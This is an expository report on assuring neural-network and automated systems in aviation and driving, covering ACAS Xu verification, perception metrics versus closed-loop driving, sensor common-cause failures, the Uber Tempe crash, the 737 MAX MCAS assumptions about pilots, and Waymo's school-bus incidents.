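The search ran on the networks, so we can't tell from it which of the collisions the original table would also have produced. Some may come from errors in compressing the table. In 2021, Damour and colleagues introduced the *Safety Net*, a design for ACAS Xu that corrects such errors. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center have since compared many versions of it and released the first public implementation. After training a network, they compare its answer with the table's at every grid point, meaning every combination of inputs for which the table has an entry. Where the two differ, they store the table's answer in a second, much smaller table. In flight, the system checks this second table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

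Christensen and colleagues tried the design on two simplified public stand-ins for ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points, all networks together | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size with the correcting table | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

With the correcting table, the answers match at all the grid points. The match does not depend on training the network well, because a worse network needs a larger correcting table. Testing a network on its own training data, usually a mistake, makes sense here because the aim is to copy a known table. In the design study, the networks for turns made more errors, relative to the size of their correcting task, than those for climbs. Christensen and colleagues suspect the cause is the same jump in the angle at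 180 degrees that Bak and Tran blamed for a collision. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which change smoothly all the way round.

This is an improvement over checking ten properties, because it compares every stored answer with the specification. But the specification must also be good enough to keep aircraft apart. The table's designers balanced collisions against needless alerts, assuming that intruders move in certain random ways, and did not try to guarantee that no encounter ends in a collision. If the table's advice leads to a collision in some encounter, a perfect copy will give the same advice. In Leveson's terms, the match is evidence of reliability but does not establish safety.

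Aircraft also spend nearly all their time between grid points. The Safety Net rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original systems, as Christensen and colleagues describe them, blend the scores of neighbouring points. The stand-in for turns has 41 values for the direction to the intruder. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At that limit, an intruder 10,000 feet away shifts by about 785 feet, more than the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. The advice may still be good, since a sensible table changes slowly in most places, but the exact match does not establish that.

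Christensen and colleagues write that the system has been tested on "every possible scenario". Each scenario is one situation at one moment, and both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. They say clearly elsewhere that the stand-ins are much reduced. A similarly fine grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, compared with 53,792 in the stand-in.

Fixing the speeds also makes separation easier to prove. Bak and Tran cite an earlier closed-loop proof for a version of the same stand-in for turns, with the aircraft flying at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. That proof took 227 hours of processor time. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. The collisions appeared when they let the speeds vary. Since a Safety Net already rounds its inputs, the same backward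 search should work well on it, and running the search over a range of speeds would test separation much better than the match with the table does.

### Proofs that cover every later step

Some problems in the 2026 competition concern closed loops, for smaller systems. In the cersyve benchmark, the proposers build the controlled machine's motion into the network that entrants check. The tools must then prove that a chosen region of states contains no forbidden state, and that a machine inside the region is still inside after the next step. If both hold, a machine that starts in the region never reaches a forbidden state, however long it runs. Bozga and Sifakis used the same kind of argument for traffic. A property of a single step can therefore guarantee safety for a whole journey, but only if it covers the network and the motion together and its conclusion re-establishes its starting condition.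 Property 3 covers only the network, and its conclusion does not do this.

The machines in cersyve have between two and six state variables. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. It replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so a proof applies to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

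The state of an ACAS Xu encounter is not much larger than these, so its size alone does not rule out such a proof. But no such proof is possible for the early prototype over its full range of speeds, because some normal starting points actually lead to collisions. Engineers would first have to change the networks, extend the system's range or restrict the speeds.

A proof of separation would also need an assumption about the intruder, since no system can guarantee separation from a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it. When both aircraft carry compatible equipment, ACAS X coordinates their manoeuvres. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the aircraft with the lower radio address chooses its manoeuvre first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Turn Left". A proof could include this exchange and drop the assumption that the intruder flies straight. It would then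 depend on the message arriving and on the other crew or autopilot obeying it, and it would not cover a glider with no equipment to receive it.

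## Do training data and accuracy scores predict how the whole car behaves?

The ACAS Xu networks were trained to reproduce a table of correct answers. Nobody can write such a table for a car's object detector, because it would need an entry for every possible camera image. Developers train the detector on pictures in which people have marked the cars, cyclists and pedestrians, then score it on marked pictures that were not used in training. The simplest score is *recall*, the share of real objects that the detector finds. The most common is *mean average precision*, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 100 and also penalises reports of objects that are not there.

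Any such score is an average, so it depends on which pictures are in the test. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the error that matters in use as

G = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] × O(x).

The sum runs over all inputs x. The bracket is 1 when the network's answer N(x) differs from the correct answer f(x), and 0 otherwise. O(x) is the probability of that input occurring in operation. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 40% in fog. If 1% of the pedestrians in the test are in fog, it misses 1.4% overall. In a city where 20% of them are in fog, the same detector misses 8.8%.

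Engineers call such a difference between the training data and the conditions of use a *distribution shift*. They can allow for it if they know the miss rate in fog and how often the city is foggy, but not if the pictures never included fog. Even a test that matched the city perfectly would measure only the detector. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a 2026 position paper, Zheng, Ruchkin and 12 colleagues argue that one model's strong benchmark result does not establish that the system around it behaves correctly. Several recent experiments support this.

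### Equal errors with unequal effects

In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) added errors to perfect detections from recorded drives. A planner then used the altered detections to drive a simulated car in a closed loop. The best possible driving score is 1.

| Error added | mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too close | 83.2 | 0.935 |
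| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too far away | 83.3 | 0.858 |
| Objects turned by 45 degrees | 100 | 0.654 |
| Detections half a second late | 100 | 0.898 |

Placing objects too close and placing them too far away lowered mAP by almost the same amount. Placing them too far away made the driving worse, but placing them too close slightly improved it, because measures of collision risk got better. Turning the objects worsened the driving most but did not lower mAP. This version of mAP compares only the centres of objects, while a planner also needs to know where the corners of a lorry are.

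These errors were artificial, since a real detector does not shift every nearby object by the same 0.6 metres. Tanaka and colleagues also scored real detectors on a measure that penalises placing objects too far away. BEVFusion did better than CenterPoint on mAP (68.4 against 56.3) but worse on the new measure (26.0 against 36.9). The team did not use either detector to drive a simulated car, so these scores do not show which would make the car safer.

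In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) ran a real detector on recorded drives at a low and a high image resolution and passed both sets of results, errors included, to a braking controller. In one set of 3,376 frames, the higher resolution changed the controller's loss, a measure of how bad its decision was, in only 273. Across several datasets and planners, between 34% and 62% of the changes that affected the loss raised it. In one frame, the detector found a bus at the higher resolution that it had missed at the lower one, but the system misjudged the bus's position, placed it in the car's path and braked hard unnecessarily.

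"Worse" here includes needless braking as well as braking too little, so these percentages do not measure danger. Pham Cong and Luong judged each decision on its own and did not follow what the car did afterward. Still, a developer who used the higher resolution on every frame would not have reliably improved the braking, even over a larger set of 850 scenes.

Several groups have proposed scores that weight errors by their consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) weights each error by the effort a planner would need to avoid a collision. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors about objects with errors about lanes. In a set of simulated accidents, it identified dangerous mistakes that conventional scores did not capture. These scores are probably better guides than mAP, but calculating them requires a model of what the rest of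 the car will do. Pham Cong and Luong found that the same change in detection could help one planner and harm another. A detector's supplier therefore cannot calculate one safety-weighted score that is valid for every customer.

### When the car's decisions change the pictures

Test pictures usually come from careful human driving. If a planner steers slightly wrong, the car moves to a position that the human drivers seldom occupied. The network has had less training on such positions, so its next error may be larger. Wang, Jiang and colleagues call this the snowball effect in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). They compared planners' published results on recorded drives with the same planners' results in a simulator where the other traffic reacts.

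Wang and colleagues compared how far seven planners' paths strayed from the human driver's path with how well the planners drove in simulation. The planner with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving, but the ranks in their table give about −0.14. Either way, seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

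A newer score did much better. It checks each four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route, and its rank correlation with scores in simulated driving was 0.90 across eight planners. This is the best evidence here that a test on recordings can predict how planners will rank in simulated driving. But the simulated driving score also rewards completing the route. The progress part of the new score had a correlation of 0.83 with it, and the collision part only 0.45. SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, came fifth of the eight in simulated driving. The 0.90 correlation is therefore less informative for a regulator who cares mainly about collisions than for a developer who wants the car to complete its route.

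*iPad* (2025) reports that, among 20 saved versions of a single planner, those that did better on collision measures in recorded traffic tended to drive worse in the simulator. The paper suggests that this happens because recorded traffic does not react. If the planner slows the car where the human driver did not, the car behind carries on as recorded and hits it, although a real driver would have braked.

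### Two sensors that miss the same pedestrian

Car makers add sensors partly so that one can find what another misses. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same object with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in 1,000,000.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that defeats both sensors. These misses alone happen with probability

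0.05 × 0.001 = 1 in 20,000.

That is 50 times as often. Improving both sensors to 1 miss in 10,000 would make joint misses 100 times rarer if the sensors failed independently, but only about 10 times rarer if 5% of misses still had a shared cause. An engineer who knows nothing about shared causes cannot safely claim a joint miss rate better than 1 in 1,000 for the original sensors, which is the rate for one sensor alone.

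This can happen even if the sensors are not connected. Suppose fog covers 1% of driving, and each sensor misses 5% of objects in fog and 0.05% at other times. Each sensor then misses about 1 object in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss the same object about once in 40,000, nearly always in fog. Testing the sensors separately would never reveal this joint rate. By the rule of three, showing directly that joint misses are rarer than one in a million would require testing both sensors together on 3 million objects without a joint miss.

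Misses also cluster in time. Two detectors could have the same recall, each finding a pedestrian in 90% of frames, and feed a tracker that drops her after five missed frames in a row. If one detector's misses are independent, it misses all five frames in about one of every 100,000 five-frame runs. If the other has a 90% chance of missing again after each miss, perhaps because her coat is dark, it misses all five in about one of every 15.

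### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the National Transportation Safety Board (2019), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

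| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Labelled her "other" from the laser scanner, and treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Labelled her a vehicle again, still stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | Predicted that the bicycle would continue along the next lane |
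| 1.5 | Labelled her "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alarm and began to slow the car |

The car was about 110 metres away when its radar first detected her. At 44 mph, it could have stopped in about 28 metres by braking at 7 metres per second squared. The detection would have passed a test that measured only whether the sensors had found something.

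But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, which a few seconds of her earlier positions would have shown. The software also could not label someone as a pedestrian unless she was near a crossing, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing elsewhere. An accuracy score counts a wrong label as an error in one frame, so it does not measure the loss of the position history that the planner needed.

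Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake for no reason. During the delay, the software held back hard braking while it checked the hazard, and the company relied on the human operator to step in. When the delay ended, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the start of the delay, it would have reached her slightly later, at roughly 16 mph.

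The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's installation disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the car's brake unit had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at under 10 mph in the other three.

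The operator was looking down at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The crash shows that the tracker depended on stable labels from the detector, which recall does not measure, but a single crash of experimental software does not show how often labels mislead planners.

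### Working out what a controller needs

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculated this kind of requirement before any accident. They studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental system for steering aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

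They modelled only the controller and the aircraft's motion, leaving out the network. A program then calculated the weakest assumption about the network's estimates under which the aircraft stays safe, much as Rushby had done for the self-checking pair. To keep the model small, they divided position and heading into three ranges each.

The result allows for harmless errors. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right. If the network wrongly reports either that the aircraft is near the line or that it is pointing straight ahead, the controller still turns left. If the network makes both mistakes at once, the controller steers straight ahead and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. A score that weights every error equally would count one double mistake the same as two single ones, but only the double mistake is dangerous here.

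Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the modelled aircraft stays safe if TaxiNet's estimates satisfy the assumption. They consider it infeasible to prove that the estimates do, so they propose a monitor that checks them during taxiing. Using TaxiNet's measured errors on 11,108 images, they calculated how often the monitor would find a violation. For both a more and a less accurate version of the network, the probability of at least one violation approached certainty as the journey got longer. A violation does not mean that the aircraft has left the taxiway, but the system would need a safe response each time.

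The monitor receives only the network's estimates, since the aircraft has no independent record of its true position. If the camera froze at the start and the network kept estimating that the aircraft was near the line and pointing straight ahead, the monitor would never flag a problem. This is harmless in the model, where an aircraft that starts on the line and goes straight stays on the line, but a real aircraft might drift off it in a crosswind.

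### One probability for several components

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs, simulated tests and suppliers' promises into a single probability for a whole system. In its main example, a car has to keep a minimum distance from the one in front. It measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three values. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow, but the camera has no guarantee.

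When both guarantees apply, two of the three values are accurate, so the middle value must be accurate. This proof covers 35% of the simulated scenes, so Vin and colleagues could spend all their testing time on the other 65%. They also proved that the controller commands full braking when the measured distance is too short, but they assumed that the brakes then slow the car enough at least 99% of the time.

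To combine two contracts that hold with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the tool uses the fact that both hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This is true even if the two components fail for the same reason, so the calculation avoids the mistake of multiplying small failure probabilities as if the failures were independent. It assumes only that the pieces of evidence were independent, which is a weaker condition. The combined figure is conservative. If the brakes are at 99%, for example, it can never exceed 99%.

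After eight hours of simulation, Vin and colleagues could state with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole car undivided for the same time gave 91.55% at the same confidence, a figure the divided analysis had passed within 15 minutes. Building guarantees from parts therefore has a real advantage, especially when developers retrain one component often and would otherwise have to repeat every test. But 94.59% still allows the car to get too close in about one in 18 cases, and Vin and colleagues describe the example as simplified.

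The sensors in the simulation are also simple. Each adds an error to the true distance. The laser fails more often in rain and snow, but the camera's error is small in all weather. The model therefore leaves out snowstorms that blind both sensors, and shared failures like this are why a second sensor adds less protection than it seems to. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

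Even a realistic simulation describes one mix of conditions. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) therefore give both the chance that the system stays safe if their model of its vision errors is right and the chance that the model still applies in a new environment, which they calculate from runs recorded there. If the new environment differs a lot from the old one, the second probability falls, and users can see that the guarantee has weakened. The method needs data from the new environment and a controller whose behaviour is known, and Peper and colleagues tried it only on two small problems, one of them a simulated car climbing a hill.

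### A separate guarantee for fog

Another approach is to analyse different conditions separately instead of averaging over them. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones and analyses the safety of taxiing for each group. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses real photographs to study a car's object detector. It divides the detector's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to work, into situations such as "rain, night", and keeps a separate guarantee for each.

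They trained a detector on 70,000 street pictures and tested it on 10,000 others. For people, the results included these:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

The estimate is (found + 1) / (found + missed + 2), which pulls small samples towards one half. The overall figure describes clear days well but fog at dawn or dusk very badly. It looks precise because it rests on nearly 25,000 people, but only 22 of them were in such fog. With so few people, the true recall there could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. *CUBICS* reports this uncertainty along with the estimate. A company could then keep its cars off the road in such fog or collect more pictures of it.

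The guarantees hold only if the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, the list of situations is complete, and each picture is labelled correctly. The first assumption fails if, for example, the rate on rainy nights is much higher for people in dark clothes. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into the fog category, the estimate for fog rose misleadingly. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each would make 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the whole test.

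*CUBICS* also counts a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as one directly in front of the car, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge. So far it covers only one component, and they leave combining guarantees across components to future work. In principle, a planner's contract could take the detector's guarantee for fog as its assumption. But the planner would also need information about how long a pedestrian is likely to stay undetected and whether the radar will miss her as well, which recall in fog does not provide.

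## Can the human operator be counted on to close the gap?

A detector that often misses people in fog is less dangerous if somebody is watching the road and ready to brake. Many safety analyses therefore include a person as a component, with an assumed reaction and reaction time. Uber relied on its operator in this way during the one-second braking delay in Tempe.

Aircraft makers write down their assumptions about how pilots will respond. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the assumptions made for that aircraft. Its 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, lists four that Boeing based on FAA guidance: pilots will readily recognise a control movement they did not command, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the controls, and follow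 the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Assumptions about how pilots will respond to failures affect how engineers build the aircraft. Manufacturers classify each hazard as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines how strict the safety requirements are for the equipment involved. A failure that the crew is expected to correct promptly gets a milder class than the same failure left alone. In effect, the pilot has a contract to respond quickly and correctly, provided the failure is easy to recognise and the pilot is in practice, and both conditions depend on the aircraft itself.

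### The practice that automation removes

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of how automation affects the people who supervise it. Most of its examples come from chemical plants and similar industries. Bainbridge starts with designers who consider operators unreliable and try to remove them. The designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are often the hardest tasks, and they come up rarely.

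Physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine do this may be a beginner again. If the process then behaves oddly, that operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. A person usually has to step in because something has gone wrong, so the job calls for more skill than usual.

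Operators also need a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An operator who has to take over within seconds acts on very little information. Continuous monitoring would help, but experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

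Bainbridge still sees a role for human operators. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is cheap and simple, but an aircraft in the air cannot shut down, so its crew needs frequent practice in a realistic simulator. She thinks only an automatic response can handle failures that develop within a few seconds, and that nobody should build the plant if a reliable response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Trainers can teach general problem-solving strategies, but Bainbridge finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

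Her paper is mainly an argument and gives no estimate of how often these problems cause accidents. But the problems seem to have lasted. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review with case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

### One sensor and an assumed reaction

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, was high. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. A high reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the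 control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The NTSB describes three flights on which the left sensor gave a false high reading.

| Flight | Difference between the sensors | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the aircraft's previous flight | About 20° | Countered several nose-down movements, then cut electric power to the tail surface and adjusted it by hand | Landed |
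| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not the last few fully | Crashed, 189 dead |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° | Countered two movements, then apparently cut the power, but the nose stayed heavy | Crashed, 157 dead |

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. It classified this hazard as "major", partly because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting the electric power. Pilots had tried the failure in a simulator, but Boeing produced it by moving the tail surface directly, at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots felt the nose drop and the controls grow heavy, and they could see the trim wheel turning.

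On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Boeing left these out of its tests because it was examining how pilots respond to the movement, whatever its cause. Ignoring causes weakened Boeing's analysis, although it had strengthened Rushby's analysis of the self-checking pair. The fault that required pilots to respond quickly also made it harder for them to do so, much as fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

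The Ethiopian crash also shows that knowing the procedure may not be enough. In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that explained how a false reading could cause repeated nose-down movements and told pilots to cut power to the electric trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutoff switches, and flight data suggest that they used them. The aircraft was still out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim adjustments about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the power was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

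Two of the three flights crashed, a failure rate of 67%, but with so few flights the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Investigators also looked at these flights because of the crashes, so crews who easily handled similar faults may be missing from the sample. The NTSB's chairman said the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. There is good support for the report's narrower conclusion that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts could affect a crew's response.

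Bainbridge's argument that operators get bored and lose practice explains only part of this case, since the pilots were flying by hand within minutes of take-off. Her remark that large numbers of flashing red lights confuse operators fits it better. The NTSB also compares the case with Air France flight 447, where French investigators found that a succession of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose blocked airspeed probes.

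In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed but found that certification still did not require them. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots.

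The NTSB asked for better designs, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. Some researchers are wary of such remedies. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes Bainbridge's idea that a solution can make the problem worse and applies it to specialists who try to fix human error through training, procedures, design and automation. For example, a new alert meant to clarify a failure also adds to the number of alerts a pilot has to deal with.

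### How long drivers take to resume control

Some automated cars drive themselves on certain roads and prompt the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 people took to resume control when prompted in a simulated automated car at 70 mph. The situation was not urgent, and they could take as long as they liked. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had only been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds when they had another task.

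A car at 70 mph travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7. A designer who allowed for the median driver would leave half of drivers without enough time. A safety analysis also needs an estimate of how long the slowest one in a hundred drivers would take, and twenty-six people are too few to provide one.

In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster on average when the situation was more urgent. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet or looking at something other than the road. They were faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Experiments that repeat takeover requests therefore probably underestimate how long drivers would take on the road, where a request may come after months without one.

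These times also measure only when a driver starts to steer or brake. By Bainbridge's argument, a driver can have both hands on the wheel before understanding what the surrounding traffic is doing, so a quick takeover is not necessarily safe.

### Waymo's cars and the school buses

Driverless taxis can still get advice from remote-assistance staff. The clearest public evidence of errors by these staff comes from an investigation involving school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, because children may be crossing the road. From September 2025, Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta.

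In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes an interaction between two parts of its software. The software already had a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After this change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the older feature then moved the car forward. The feature had not caused this behaviour before.

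Engineers found the fault in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, reporting 12 traffic citations. The company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving and leaving, and Waymo declined.

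Phil Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, doubts that Waymo's explanation is complete. He points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car does not visibly stop or even slow down, whereas the recall describes cars that stop, or begin to, and then move off. If he is right, there was at least one other cause, and fixing the one in the recall report would not have been enough.

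Koopman also compares the cars with human drivers. Austin had recorded 24 violations for a Waymo fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars, against roughly 1 per 100 for everyone else. But a taxi may drive ten times as far in a day as a private car and so meet many more buses, which weakens the comparison. Koopman also quotes a school police official who said that about 98% of ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket that semester, and takes this as a sign that people learn. But if only about 1% of drivers get a ticket, nearly all of them would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing from the first. A fair comparison would use the number of violations per stopped bus encountered, for both Waymo and human drivers.

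Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA has identified came after the software fix. NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to look for their causes. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The total in NHTSA's own file is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

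Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, adds that the company will answer NHTSA's questions and welcomes further discussion of how recalls should work for software that keeps changing. Waymo's statement is compatible with the later incidents, which may have happened mostly between November and March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one on 25 March. Seven months without a citation is encouraging, but schools were closed for the summer during that time, and a citation usually requires a bus with a camera.

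### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

In at least one of these incidents, a remote assistant's answer contributed directly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. Shortly before 8 am on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, an empty Waymo car in Austin came towards a school bus that had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

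The software had done the right thing until a person overruled it, so this failure differed from the one in the recall. A count of cars passing buses would include both without distinguishing them, but an update that corrected the recalled fault would not fix this one. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In its preliminary report, it does not explain why the assistant answered "No" or say whether assistants contributed to any other incident, so there is no basis for blaming them for most of the incidents after the update.

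Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four before the Waymo car and one after it.

A remote assistant lacks the picture of the situation that Bainbridge's operators built up before a shift. The question comes from a street the assistant was not watching, and a quick answer is useful because the car is holding up traffic. How the software uses the answer also matters. Suppose it sends the question "Is the bus loading children?" only when it already puts the probability of "Yes" at 90%, and assistants are right 98% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, 900 concern buses that are loading. The assistants wrongly answer "No" to 18 of these, and correctly answer "No" to 98 of the other 100. About one "No" in six is therefore wrong.

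These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. When a machine is probably right, many answers that contradict it will be mistakes. Waiting behind a bus takes a minute or so, while passing one could kill a child, so the software could respond to a "No" by asking a second person. In the example, if the two assistants erred independently, only about one double "No" in 270 would be wrong. If both were looking at the same unclear picture, the second answer would add much less.

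### When people rescue the system

People also prevent accidents that the design would have allowed. The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight had the same false sensor reading and confusing alerts as the crew that crashed. The captain noticed that the aircraft was pushing its own nose down. He cut power to the motor that moves the tail surface, restored it, saw the problem return almost immediately and cut it again. This test showed the crew what they had to keep switched off. They worked through three checklists and flew the rest of the way adjusting the tail surface by hand.

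The hazard remained after the rescue. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. A different crew then flew the aircraft on its next flight, Lion Air 610, which crashed.

A better-known rescue took place in New York in January 2009, when geese disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 at about 2,800 feet. The airline had a checklist for losing both engines, but its designers had assumed the failure would happen at cruising altitude, where the pilots would have much more time to restart them. The pilots completed only part of the checklist before landing on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. A procedure or automatic system written for the high-altitude case would probably not have directed the plane to the river.

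Remote staff can help after a crash. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The assistant did not have to be in the car to do this, but did have to understand what had happened.

These cases show that people can rescue a system, but not how often they do. Accident investigators study failures in detail, while a successful correction may leave at most a line in a maintenance log. A tally of accidents blamed on human error therefore exaggerates the harm people do, though a collection of famous rescues has the opposite bias.

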